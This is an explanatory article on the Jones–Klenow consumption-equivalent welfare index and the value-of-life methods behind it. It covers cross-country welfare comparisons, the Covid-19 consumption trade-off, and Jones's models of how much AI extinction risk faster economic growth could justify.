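# Jones–Klenow consumption-equivalent welfare and its use in valuing lives against AI risk

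## How a utility function sets the value of a year of life

Consumption-equivalent welfare measures how good life is in a country in terms of American consumption. It is the factor, λ, by which one would have to multiply consumption in the United States to make life there as good as life in another country or year. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, economists at Stanford University, introduced it in *Beyond GDP?* (2010), combining data on consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality.

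Including mortality in a consumption-equivalent welfare measure requires valuing a year of life in terms of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, on the figures in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*. A calculation about Covid-19 deaths and Jones's models of extinction risk from artificial intelligence use the same valuation method. The AI models are not applications of the welfare index, however, because they leave out leisure and inequality.

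### Small risks and the value of a statistical life

People put a price on risks to their lives when they take a dangerous job for higher pay or buy a smoke detector. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from a hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

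This value is a rate that holds for small quantities. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) works through a similar example in *Mortality Risk Valuation* and warns that the result is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Usher (1973), in *An Imputation to the Measure of Economic Growth*, illustrates the point by noting that a butter price of 25 cents a pound does not imply that a customer would pay $20,000 to eat 40 tons.

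Much of the earlier work had valued a life by the earnings lost to death. Usher objected that a man could use forgone earnings to decide how much life insurance to buy, but that using them as the value of life would make housewives and old people worthless. He argued that the value of life should instead be based on what a person would pay to avoid a small probability of death, so that someone who would pay $500 to escape a 1-in-1,000 risk values his life at $500,000. The evidence Usher could find varied widely. Extra pay for working underground implied that some miners valued their lives at as little as $34,000, while a military decision to produce an ejector seat implied a value of $4.5 million per pilot.

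US agencies now value a statistical life at about $14 million. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, according to the figures that accompany its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). For the Department of Health and Human Services, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

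EPA's default value of a statistical life is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts are supposed to update to the year of their analysis. Jones's figure of six is based on this value. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, saying that it lacked confidence in the modelling. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the costs of regulation are also uncertain, yet EPA still counts them. The agency's general guidance still gives the $7.4 million figure.

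### Death at zero, and a constant for being alive

Getting from a VSL to the value of a year takes a utility function. Jones uses a standard one with a constant added:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ ≠ 1

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

Here u(c) is flow utility, the well-being a person gets from one year of life at consumption c, and log is the natural logarithm. The curvature γ determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists call this family constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility and use it widely in macroeconomics and finance, usually without the ū.

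Economists can usually leave the constant out of a utility function because it doesn't affect most choices. Someone deciding how much to save compares the utility of different levels of consumption, and adding 7 to each utility doesn't change which is highest. The constant does matter when one alternative is death, an observation that Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), credit to Sherwin Rosen (1988). If lifetime utility is flow utility multiplied by life expectancy, a larger constant makes extra years more attractive relative to extra goods.

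Setting the utility of death to zero is arbitrary, since setting it to 5 and adding 5 to ū would leave every choice unchanged. But once death is set to zero, a life worth living must have positive utility. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative at every level of consumption (with γ = 2 it is −1/c), so without a positive ū every life would have lower utility than death.

As consumption grows, the negative term −1/c approaches zero, so flow utility approaches ū but never reaches it. Log utility instead rises without limit, though slowly.

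### From utility to years of consumption

Take a person with LE years left to live, each worth u(c), and ignore discounting. A small probability p of dying now costs that person p · LE · u(c) in expected utility. Giving up a small fraction α of this year's consumption costs α · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of consumption. The most the person would pay to avoid the risk makes the two costs equal:

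α = p · LE · u(c)/[u′(c)·c]

The last factor is the value of a year of life:

v(c) = u(c)/[u′(c)·c]

A year of life is worth u(c) in utility. Dividing by u′(c) converts this into consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it in years of consumption. The units of utility cancel out.

If utility were proportional to consumption, v would equal 1, and a year of life would be worth only the goods consumed in it. The curvature of the utility function normally makes v higher. Multiplying consumption by marginal utility values every unit like the last one bought, while u(c) includes the much greater value of necessities such as food and shelter. Jones likens the difference to consumer surplus.

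A person who pays α·c to remove a risk p of death has a VSL of α·c/p, which equals LE · v · c. So v is the VSL divided by remaining life expectancy and by annual consumption. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) started from the EPA's VSL of $7.4 million, which they applied to people aged 25 to 55. Life expectancy at age 40 was about 40 more years, so the VSL came to $185,000 per year of life. Dividing that by 2006 consumption of $31,000 per person gives 5.97, or about 6. With v = 6, a 40-year-old would give up 0.0001 × 40 × 6 = 2.4% of a year's consumption, or $744, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death.

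The value of v could easily have been different. Hall and colleagues report that estimates of the value of a life-year typically run from $100,000 to $400,000. Dividing that range by the $45,000 of consumption they use for 2020 gives a v of about 2 to 9. Hall and Jones earlier used a VSL of $3 million, near the low end of the estimates they surveyed.

Discounting future years also raises the value of a life-year. The health department discounts them, so Kearsley divides the VSL by 23.1 years, which is the remaining life expectancy at 40 (40.7 years) discounted at 3% a year. This gives $611,000 per life-year, compared with about $346,000 without discounting. Applying the department's method to the 2006 figures would raise v from 6 to about 10.

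### What happens to v as people get richer

With v fixed at 6 for today's average American, the choice of γ determines ū. The algebra is easiest with consumption measured in multiples of today's US average, so that c = 1 now. Putting the utility function into the definition of v gives

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ) if γ ≠ 1

v(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

At c = 1, ū is 6 in the log case. With γ = 2 the formula becomes ū − 1 = 6, so ū = 7, and with γ = 3 it becomes ū − 0.5 = 6, so ū = 6.5.

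| Curvature γ | ū | v(c) | v at half today's consumption | v today | v at twice today's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 + log c | 5.3 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 7c − 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.1 | 6 | 25.5 |

All three functions give v = 6 for today's average American, but they give different values at almost any other level of consumption. With log utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption would have to grow about 400-fold for v to double to 12. With γ = 2, v rises linearly and doubles when consumption grows by 86%. With γ = 3, v rises with the square of consumption and doubles when consumption grows by 39%.

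Flow utility today is 6 in all three rows. With γ = 2 it cannot exceed 7, so unlimited wealth could add only a sixth to what an average American gets from a year of life. With γ = 3, unlimited wealth could add only a twelfth. Many of the AI models' results on risking lives for growth follow from these limits.

Hall and Jones had already used the mechanism to explain why rich countries spend so much on medicine. For someone who already lives comfortably, a third car adds little utility, but another year of life adds a full year's worth. In most of their simulations, the optimal share of US output spent on health exceeds 30% by 2050. Hall and Jones used γ = 2 as their baseline, citing research on saving, asset prices and labour supply. Many earlier authors had kept γ below 1 because they left out the constant.

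Usher left out the constant term and made annual utility a power of consumption, c^β, which fixes v at 1/β for rich and poor alike. Fitting β to a value of life of $150,000, he found that counting longer lives raised Canada's growth rate between 1926 and 1968 from 2.25% to about 2.8% a year. The β values he used for this put v between roughly 2 and 4. He thought the main drawback of this form was that it gives longevity no value apart from consumption.

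One can check whether v rises with income, and how fast. Starting from v = 6, a 1% rise in consumption raises the VSL by about 1.2% under log utility and by about 2.2% with γ = 2, if life expectancy stays the same. Hall and Jones cite two studies, one by Costa and Kahn and one by Hammitt, Liu and Liu, which suggest that the value of life grows roughly twice as fast as income, favouring γ = 2. They also concede that richer Americans do not seem to spend proportionally more on health, though insurance may hide the effect. The health department raises the VSL one-for-one with real earnings (Kearsley), which implies a constant v. This is closer to log utility than to γ = 2, but it is an assumption for updating a figure, so it counts for less than the studies do.

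William Nordhaus provides a different sort of check. Jones recounts in *Life and growth* that Nordhaus asked friends and colleagues whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the average income of 1900, or the reverse. Over that century, American life expectancy rose from under 50 years to 77, and average incomes rose about sevenfold. Nordhaus used the informal survey and other evidence to argue that the two gains were about equally important.

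If consumption rose in step with income, log utility with v = 6 makes 77 years at 1900 incomes and 50 years at 2000 incomes almost equal in value. The first life is worth 77 × 4.05 = 312 units of utility, and the second is worth 50 × 6 = 300. With γ = 2 the result is not credible, because flow utility at a seventh of modern consumption is 7 − 7 = 0, which would make the average American of 1900 no better off alive than dead.

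The problem starts well before v reaches zero. With γ = 2, v drops below 1 at about 29% of today's US consumption. Below that level, the function implies that people would be better off accepting a higher risk of death in return for proportionally more consumption if they survive. Rosen noticed this too. A year of life includes that year's consumption, so it is hard to see how the year could be worth less than the consumption alone. The AI models mostly avoid the problem because they consider consumption at or above today's US level. Comparisons across countries have to include lower levels, and Jones and Klenow used log utility for their main results.

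## 2010–2020: comparing countries' welfare, then weighing Covid-19 deaths

GDP per person in France was about two-thirds of the American figure in 2005. But the French lived nearly three years longer, worked about 40% fewer hours and had less unequal consumption. Jones and Klenow, who published the final version of their paper in the *American Economic Review* in 2016, wanted to know how much of the gap these advantages offset.

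### A random life in another country

Jones and Klenow imagine a person behind a veil of ignorance, whom they call Rawls after the philosopher John Rawls. He knows which country he will live in but nothing else about his life. He may be rich or poor, overworked or idle, and he may die in childhood. His consumption and leisure at each age are drawn at random from those of people that age in the country in a given year, and his chances of survival come from the same year's death rates. Jones and Klenow take a utilitarian average, with equal weight for every life he might draw, and distance themselves from the rule John Rawls is best known for, which judges a society by its worst-off members.

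Let U_i(λ) be Rawls's expected lifetime utility in country i if something multiplied his consumption by λ at every age. The welfare of country i is the λ_i that solves

U_us(λ_i) = U_i(1)

If Rawls is indifferent between a random French life and a random American life with 8% less consumption, France's λ is 0.92.

A simplified case shows what goes into λ. Suppose flow utility is ū + log C + h(ℓ), where C is a person's own consumption and h(ℓ) is the utility of leisure, which here includes work at home. Ignore discounting and growth, and let consumption follow a lognormal distribution with mean c_i and variance of log consumption σ_i². Average flow utility in country i is then

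u_i = ū + log c_i + h(ℓ_i) − ½σ_i²

and lifetime utility is u_i times life expectancy, e_i. Multiplying American consumption by λ adds log λ to flow utility in each of e_us years. Making the two lifetimes equal gives four terms:

log λ_i = [(e_i − e_us)/e_us] · u_i  (life expectancy)

+ log c_i − log c_us  (consumption)

+ h(ℓ_i) − h(ℓ_us)  (leisure)

− ½(σ_i² − σ_us²)  (inequality)

The first term is the percentage gap in life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a year in country i. The second compares average consumption. The third increases as working hours fall. Jones and Klenow assume that the burden of work rises with the square of hours, so an hour cut from a long week helps more than an hour cut from a short one. The inequality term arises because utility is logarithmic in consumption, so Rawls loses more from a bad draw of consumption than he gains from an equally large good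 one.

The constant ū cancels out of every term except the one for life expectancy, so the VSL affects the index only by setting how much longevity counts. The United Nations' Human Development Index instead scales income, life expectancy and literacy from zero to one and averages them, which fixes the weight on longevity by convention.

Using log utility, Jones and Klenow chose ū so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million in 2007 prices. With average US consumption in 2007 set to 1, that makes ū = 5.00. They discounted future utility by about 1% a year (β = 0.99) and let consumption grow by 2% a year over Rawls's life. They took the distributions of consumption and working hours from household surveys in 13 countries, so the main calculation doesn't need the lognormal assumption. It also adds a fifth term, for inequality in leisure.

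### France and poorer countries

The table gives the survey results for five countries. Income and welfare are percentages of the US level. The columns between them are differences in logs, which are close to percentages when small (0.10, or 10 "log points", is about 10%). The consumption column compares the share of income consumed, because the sum starts from income.

| Country | Income | Life expectancy | Consumption share | Leisure | Consumption inequality | Leisure inequality | Sum | Welfare |
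|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 67.2 | 0.155 | −0.152 | 0.083 | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.312 | 91.8 |
| Russia | 37.0 | −0.501 | −0.248 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.032 | −0.583 | 20.7 |
| South Africa | 16.0 | −0.555 | 0.018 | 0.054 | −0.283 | −0.006 | −0.771 | 7.4 |
| China | 10.1 | −0.174 | −0.311 | −0.016 | 0.048 | −0.014 | −0.468 | 6.3 |
| Malawi | 1.3 | −0.389 | 0.012 | −0.020 | 0.058 | 0.028 | −0.310 | 0.9 |

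French life expectancy was 80.1 years against 77.4 in the United States, a difference of 3.5%. A year of French life has a flow utility of a little over 4 in this calibration, so the extra years add about 15 log points. The French consumed a smaller share of their income, 79% against 90%, which subtracts almost exactly as much. Leisure and equality bring France close to the United States. Counting children and pensioners, the average person worked 535 hours a year in France and 877 in the United States. The five terms sum to 0.312, and 67.2 × e^0.312 = 91.8.

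Income is still quite a good guide to welfare. Across the 13 countries, the two have a correlation of 0.98 in logs, because incomes differ by a factor of more than 64 and the corrections are mostly 25 to 50%. But those corrections are large for any one country. The median gap between welfare and income is about 35%, and all eight countries outside Europe and the United States are poorer by welfare than by income.

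Jones and Klenow extended the comparison to 152 countries, using national statistics and the simple four-part formula. For the 13 surveyed countries, the results of this cruder method differ from those of the detailed one by about 7% on average. Singapore is the most striking case in the larger sample. In 2007, its income was 117% of the US level and its welfare was 57%. People there consumed only 43% of income and worked about 50% more hours than Americans.

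The same method can compare one country at two dates. In the seven countries with surveys from the 1980s or early 1990s to the mid-2000s, welfare grew by 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%. Longer lives contributed 1.15 percentage points a year, slightly more than the gap between the two rates. Over a century, 3% growth multiplies living standards by about 20, compared with about 7 for 2% growth. In Botswana, by contrast, income grew by 6.3% a year from 1980 to 2007 but welfare by only 2.9%, because AIDS cut life expectancy from 60.5 to 52.1 years and the share of income going to consumption fell.

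### How much depends on the value of life

Moderate changes in the VSL don't overturn these results. Valuing a 40-year-old's life at $5 million instead of $6 million lowers the median gap between welfare and income from 35% to 30%, and valuing it at $7 million raises the gap to 40%. Problems arise from applying an American valuation to very low levels of consumption.

In the table, short lives lower Malawi's welfare by 39 log points and South Africa's by 55, even though Malawians lived ten years less than South Africans. Jones and Klenow (2016) report the values of life behind these numbers in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*. The remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth 169.7 years of consumption in the United States, 117.6 in Mexico, 72.8 in China and 12.6 in Malawi. Even the American figure is lower than the 240 in Jones's later work, which multiplies 40 remaining years by v = 6. A 40-year-old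 in Malawi almost certainly has more than 12.6 years left, so the index values a year of life there at less than that year's consumption.

Logarithms explain why. Malawians consumed a little over 1% as much as Americans, and the natural logarithm of that is about −4.3, which uses up most of the 5 units that ū provides. After the deductions for work and inequality, flow utility in Malawi is roughly 0.4, compared with about 4.7 in the United States. Living 27 years less than Americans, a shortfall of 35%, then lowers Malawi's welfare by only about 13% in the simple formula. (The full calculation gives a bigger loss because it lets consumption grow with age.)

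One can also ask how much consumption in Malawi would have to rise to make life there as good as in the United States. Economists call this a compensating variation, while the λ in the main results is an equivalent variation. The compensating variation values the missing years at American flow utility. In the simple formula, the shortfall is now 27 years out of Malawi's 50, or 54%, and multiplying by that utility, 4.7, gives 2.5 log units, a factor of 12. In the full calculation, American welfare is 106 times Malawi's by the equivalent variation and 796 times by the compensating variation.

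The choice hardly matters for rich countries and makes only a small difference for China, but for the poorest countries it matters more than any other assumption. Jones and Klenow admit that their preferred version "seems extreme" in treating short lives in very poor countries as a small loss, but they report it because it is conservative. The little direct evidence does point to low valuations. They cite a study of clean water in rural Kenya in which families' choices implied a value of $769 to $3,006 for preventing a child's death. However, families with almost no money can't pay much for anything, and one study of water is weak evidence for the value of life across a continent.

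More curvature makes the problem worse. With γ = 2, Rawls would prefer death to life in countries like Malawi, so Jones and Klenow add a fifth of average US consumption (0.20) to everyone's consumption inside the utility function. That is about 15 times what the average Malawian consumes. They chose 0.20 as a round number large enough to keep expected lifetime utility positive in every country. With this addition, the median gap between welfare and income widens to 45%. The addition is tolerable in a robustness check, but it means that the plain γ = 2 function, which Jones uses in later work, has never passed a test on the world's poor.

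The index has other limits that have less to do with the VSL. It counts years of life but not illness during them. It leaves out altruism, even within families, which could matter a great deal where families are large. It applies one set of preferences to everybody, so it values leisure the same for a Frenchman who would rather work more and an American who would rather work less. Health spending may count twice, once as consumption and again through the longer lives it buys. None of these limits clearly biases the index in the same direction for every country.

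### What a year of consumption could buy in 2020

In the spring of 2020, Hall, Jones and Klenow applied the index's valuation of life to Covid-19, a pandemic Jones later used as a benchmark for spending on AI risk. They left out leisure and inequality, assuming that everyone consumes the same amount. They asked what fraction α of one year's consumption a utilitarian would have everyone give up to avoid the deaths the virus would otherwise cause.

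The approximate answer has the same form as a single person's payment for safety:

α ≈ δ · v · LE

Here δ is the share of the population that the pandemic would kill (Jones's AI models use the letter for extinction risk), and LE is the victims' remaining life expectancy. An early model from Imperial College London implied δ = 0.81% if nobody took precautions. Victims had about 14.5 years left on average. With v = 6, α = 0.0081 × 6 × 14.5 = 70.5% of a year's consumption.

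Hall and colleagues thought this too high, partly because the approximation prices the last dollar given up like the first, as if utility had no curvature. The exact condition is that the utility lost by cutting consumption from c to λc equals the utility lost to the virus:

u(c) − u(λc) = α · c · u′(c)

where α is still the approximate answer and λ is now the fraction of consumption that people keep. With γ = 2 this becomes 1/λ = 1 + α. Putting in α = 0.705 gives λ = 0.587, so people would give up 41.3%. Log utility, which Jones and Klenow had used to compare countries, would give λ = e^(−0.705), or a sacrifice of about 51%.

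The mortality rate matters more than the curvature. An antibody study in Indiana suggested that the virus was less deadly than the Imperial model assumed, and with δ = 0.44% the exact answer falls to 28%. The draft of 6 April put the figure at 26%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Trading off consumption vs. covid-19 deaths* (2020). As v varies from 5 to 7, the higher estimate stays between 37% and 45%.

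The method counts years of life, so each death counts for less when the person had fewer years left, but the deaths of old people still add substantially to the total because the virus killed so many more of them. The largest contributions come from people aged 60 to 74, and deaths under 65 account for 23 of the 41 percentage points.

Forty-one percent of US consumption was about $6.1 trillion. Greenstone and Nigam had estimated a higher figure, $7.9 trillion, from fewer deaths (1.7 million, compared with 2.7 million for Hall and colleagues). Hall and colleagues say their allowance for diminishing marginal utility more than explains the difference. Zingales arrived at $65 trillion by assuming 7.2 million deaths and 50 lost years for each. Much of the spread comes from the epidemiology, but even researchers who agreed on the deaths would have disagreed about how far to extrapolate a VSL.

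### Why a VSL doesn't scale up

A typical policy changes a person's risk of dying this year by about 1 in 10,000, the example used in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. The risk in the Imperial projection was about 1 in 120. In *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, Hammitt (2020) worked out how the value of removing a risk changes between these sizes. He used the example of a household with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a 1-in-100 chance of death this year. Multiplying the VSL by the risk gives a value of $100,000 for removing it, which is more than the household has.

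As the household buys more safety, it will pay less for the next bit, for two reasons. It has less money left, so giving up each further dollar hurts more. It is also more likely to be alive to spend its money, which makes the money more valuable. For a household that starts with a 99% chance of survival, the second effect is small, and the result depends almost entirely on the first.

The size of the first effect depends on the wealth elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL falls when wealth falls by 1%. Hammitt's results for three elasticities are below. An elasticity of 3 is at the top of the existing estimates, and 10 is far above them.

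| Reduction in risk | VSL multiplied up | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

For risks up to about 1 in 1,000, multiplying the VSL by the risk introduces little error at ordinary elasticities. At 1 in 100, simple multiplication gives an impossible sum, and even the corrected sums are hard to believe. American households with incomes around $60,000 spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food, so it is hard to picture one paying $48,600 to remove a 1% chance of death.

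The same criticism applies to Hall and colleagues' correction. Apart from the small effect of better survival odds, their formula is algebraically the same as Hammitt's, with γ in place of his elasticity. The correction does keep the sacrifice below 100%. Without it, people with 40 years left would have to give up more than a whole year's consumption to avoid any risk above about 0.42%. But for a 1% risk of death at age 40, the corrected formula with γ = 2 still implies giving up 71% of the year's consumption. Raising γ to 10, to match the elasticity at which Hammitt's household pays $15,900, would lower the Covid-19 estimate from 41% to about 20%.

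Evidence on the elasticity doesn't support a value near 10. Most surveys find that richer people have a higher VSL, but that it rises less than proportionally with income, and reviews of wage studies put the elasticity between about 0.5 and 1. Two comparisons over time imply higher elasticities. Costa and Kahn, whom Hall and Jones cited in favour of γ = 2, found 1.5 to 2.0, and surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu gave 3.0. Both figures assume that higher incomes caused the whole rise in the VSL. Lower elasticities make the implied payments larger, so this evidence moves them further from what seems sensible.

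Hammitt suggests that people may set aside a fixed part of their budget for safety, whatever the risk, in which case the standard model fails for large risks. Or the model may be right, and people would give up nearly everything to survive. In one survey he cites, respondents who imagined having a fatal disease valued an increase in their chance of cure five times as much as an equal increase in their chance of staying solvent. The second view seems plausible for someone facing such a diagnosis but much less so for a healthy family facing a 1% risk, and few studies have examined that case.

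Among later papers, *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts the VSL downward for annual risks near 1 in 100, while *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* lists large risks as a limitation of its estimates.

The curvature correction also assumes that the entire loss of consumption falls in one year, though governments can borrow and countries can cut investment before consumption. If the loss is spread evenly over ten years, ignoring discounting, giving up 6.6% of consumption each year reduces utility by as much as giving up 41% in a single year. That adds up to 66% of a year's consumption, close to the uncorrected 70.5%.

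Age also pushes the answer up. If every year of life has the same value, a 40-year-old American's VSL is about 3.3 times that of a 75-year-old. Of 26 good surveys in a review that Hammitt cites, 14 found that older people had a lower VSL, usually by 20 to 35%, and the other 12 found no drop or a rise. Counting life-years may therefore give the old, who were most of Covid-19's victims, less weight than people give them.

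The effect of fear is less clear. During the 2003 SARS outbreak in Taiwan, people's stated willingness to pay for a vaccine implied a VSL of $3 million to $12 million, against $1.5 million to $2.2 million for fatal lung disease two years before. But when Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 studies of choices between risks with the same expected number of deaths, they found that people almost always preferred the risk that could kill many at once, though one might expect them to pay extra to avoid it.

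## 2023–2024: how much extinction risk faster growth from AI would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones applied to advanced AI the same valuation of life used for Covid-19, which threatened to kill just under 1% of Americans. He supposed that AI could raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but would also bring a probability δ of human extinction. He then asked how high a δ the faster growth would justify.

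The AI paper keeps the welfare index's constant ū and its equal weight for every person, but drops its terms for leisure and inequality. In the 2023 working paper, Jones thanks Klenow for comments but does not cite their joint paper. The AI paper's direct forerunner is Jones's 2016 paper *Life and growth*.

### Research as Russian roulette

In the simplest model in *Life and growth*, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction ḡ, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation. Jones shows that the gamble is worth taking, approximately, as long as

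ḡ > [π/(1−π)] · v(c)

If γ is 1 or more, the value of a year of life, v(c), rises as people get richer, while the odds of disaster stay the same. Eventually some generation finds the risk no longer worth taking, and growth stops. If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, v stays constant, so research that was once worth the risk remains worth it.

When research can also save lives, growth slows instead of stopping, because scientists move from consumer goods to medicine and safety. Jones had already mentioned existential risk in a 2010 draft, noting that the death rate could represent either separate deaths or one event that ends the whole economy. The AI paper uses the second interpretation and weighs that risk against much faster growth.

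### When to switch AI off

Suppose society can run AI for T years. Consumption grows at rate g while it runs, and humanity faces an extinction risk of δ per year. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant forever. For N people and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

For each person, a further year of AI costs δ · u(c) in expected utility and adds g · c · u′(c). AI should run until the two are equal, which happens when

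v(c*) = g/δ

Population and the discount rate cancel out, since they multiply the gain and the loss alike.

Jones takes g = 10% and δ = 1%, so AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, a year of AI adds 0.1 units of flow utility however rich people already are. It also carries a 1% chance of extinction, which is an expected loss of 0.06 units when utility is 6 and 0.1 when it is 10. Utility reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The cumulative probability of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

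With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The log-utility gamble is less attractive than the 55-fold rise suggests. Survivors have a flow utility of 10, but the chance of survival is only two-thirds, so expected utility rises from 6 to 6.7. As a single gamble, the 55-fold rise would be worth taking at any risk below 1 − 6/10, or 40%, so log utility would justify more risk than 33%.

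Doubling the annual risk to 2% lowers g/δ to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so AI should never be used, whatever the curvature. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones describes his two risk rates as "completely made up", and he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. By comparison, American incomes have grown at roughly 2% a year since 1870, or about 18-fold in total. With log utility, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the optimal choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to not using AI at all, and nobody has measured that risk. The effect of curvature is better grounded, because it follows from the utility function once AI is worth using at all.

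### The cutoff for a one-time risk

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption brings a single risk of extinction at the start instead of an annual risk. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the highest risk at which adoption raises expected welfare. Consumption now grows over time, and people also die from ordinary causes at a rate m, which Jones sets at 1% a year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. The discount rate minus the birth rate is also 1%.

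With γ = 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c. To get total welfare per person alive today, one discounts the 7 at 0.01 + m. The 1/c term shrinks as consumption grows, so one discounts it at the growth rate as well:

U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

Without AI, growth is 2% and welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth it is 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × 341.7 exceeds 325, so

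δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI immediately delivers infinite consumption. The second term disappears, welfare becomes 350, and the cutoff rises only to 7.1%.

If AI cuts the death rate in half as well, to 0.5% a year, welfare with 10% growth is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the cutoff jumps to 29%. The working paper gives these cutoffs:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
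|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, which would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

The low cutoffs in the other rows depend on a fixed ceiling for utility. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online post that extends Jones's models, reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that the ceiling may rise as people invent new products. Unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it would have a thousand years ago, because there are more kinds of things to buy. AI might invent a great many new products, and if this raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 would rise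 from 7% to 54%. The VSL can't be used to judge whether that is likely, because it comes from small risks at today's consumption.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Almost all of the 29% comes from lower mortality. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be 26%.

Extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't run into the ceiling on utility. Extinction takes away years of life, so Jones describes mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units". With the discounting above, a death rate of 1% gives 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years, and a rate of 0.5% gives 1/0.015 = 66.7. One could therefore accept a 25% chance of extinction in exchange for the lower rate and still expect 50 discounted years. The cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3 are just above 25% because growth adds so little utility. Notes on a talk Jones gave at Markus’ Academy in May 2023 describe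 this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives for consumption.

The comparison assumes that life expectancy would reach 200 with AI and that medicine would never improve without it. If ordinary research cut the death rate to 0.75% anyway, the cutoff with γ = 2 and 10% growth would be about 18% instead of 29%.

If AI doesn't lengthen lives, discounting the future less lowers the cutoff, and the cutoff for infinite consumption approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. This is because extinction would destroy a future of enormous value, while ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway.

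With longer lives, the 2023 paper gets the opposite result. Jones lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. With γ = 2, this raises the cutoff for extinction risk from 30% to 91% when AI brings infinite consumption and halves mortality. The effective discount rate is then 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, so the future with AI counts about eleven times as much. Part of the effect comes from population growth, because the birth rate stays the same and a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones gives a second example to show that the cutoff can be very high without this faster growth. If the same number of people are born every year and their lifespans double, an undiscounted sum of utility also doubles, which justifies a risk of up to 50%.

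Jones revised this part before *The AI Dilemma* (2024) appeared in a journal. According to the revision notes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the April 2024 version adds up lifetime utilities and lowers only the social discount rate, so people still discount their own futures as before. To someone who discounts at 1% a year, a life expectancy of 200 is worth only a third more than one of 100 (66.7 discounted years rather than 50). The cutoff for acceptable extinction risk therefore stays around 25% however much future generations count. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) gives that figure for γ = 3 even with no social discounting, and 2% or less for γ = 2 or 3 if AI brings growth alone. The cutoffs above 90% for γ = 2 and 3 come from the 2023 working paper, and the later treatment of discounting is more convincing.

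### What the utility function implies for poorer people

Jones argues that people in poor countries would accept greater risks from AI because extra consumption is worth more to them. He repeats the point in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. He also worries there that wealthy entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

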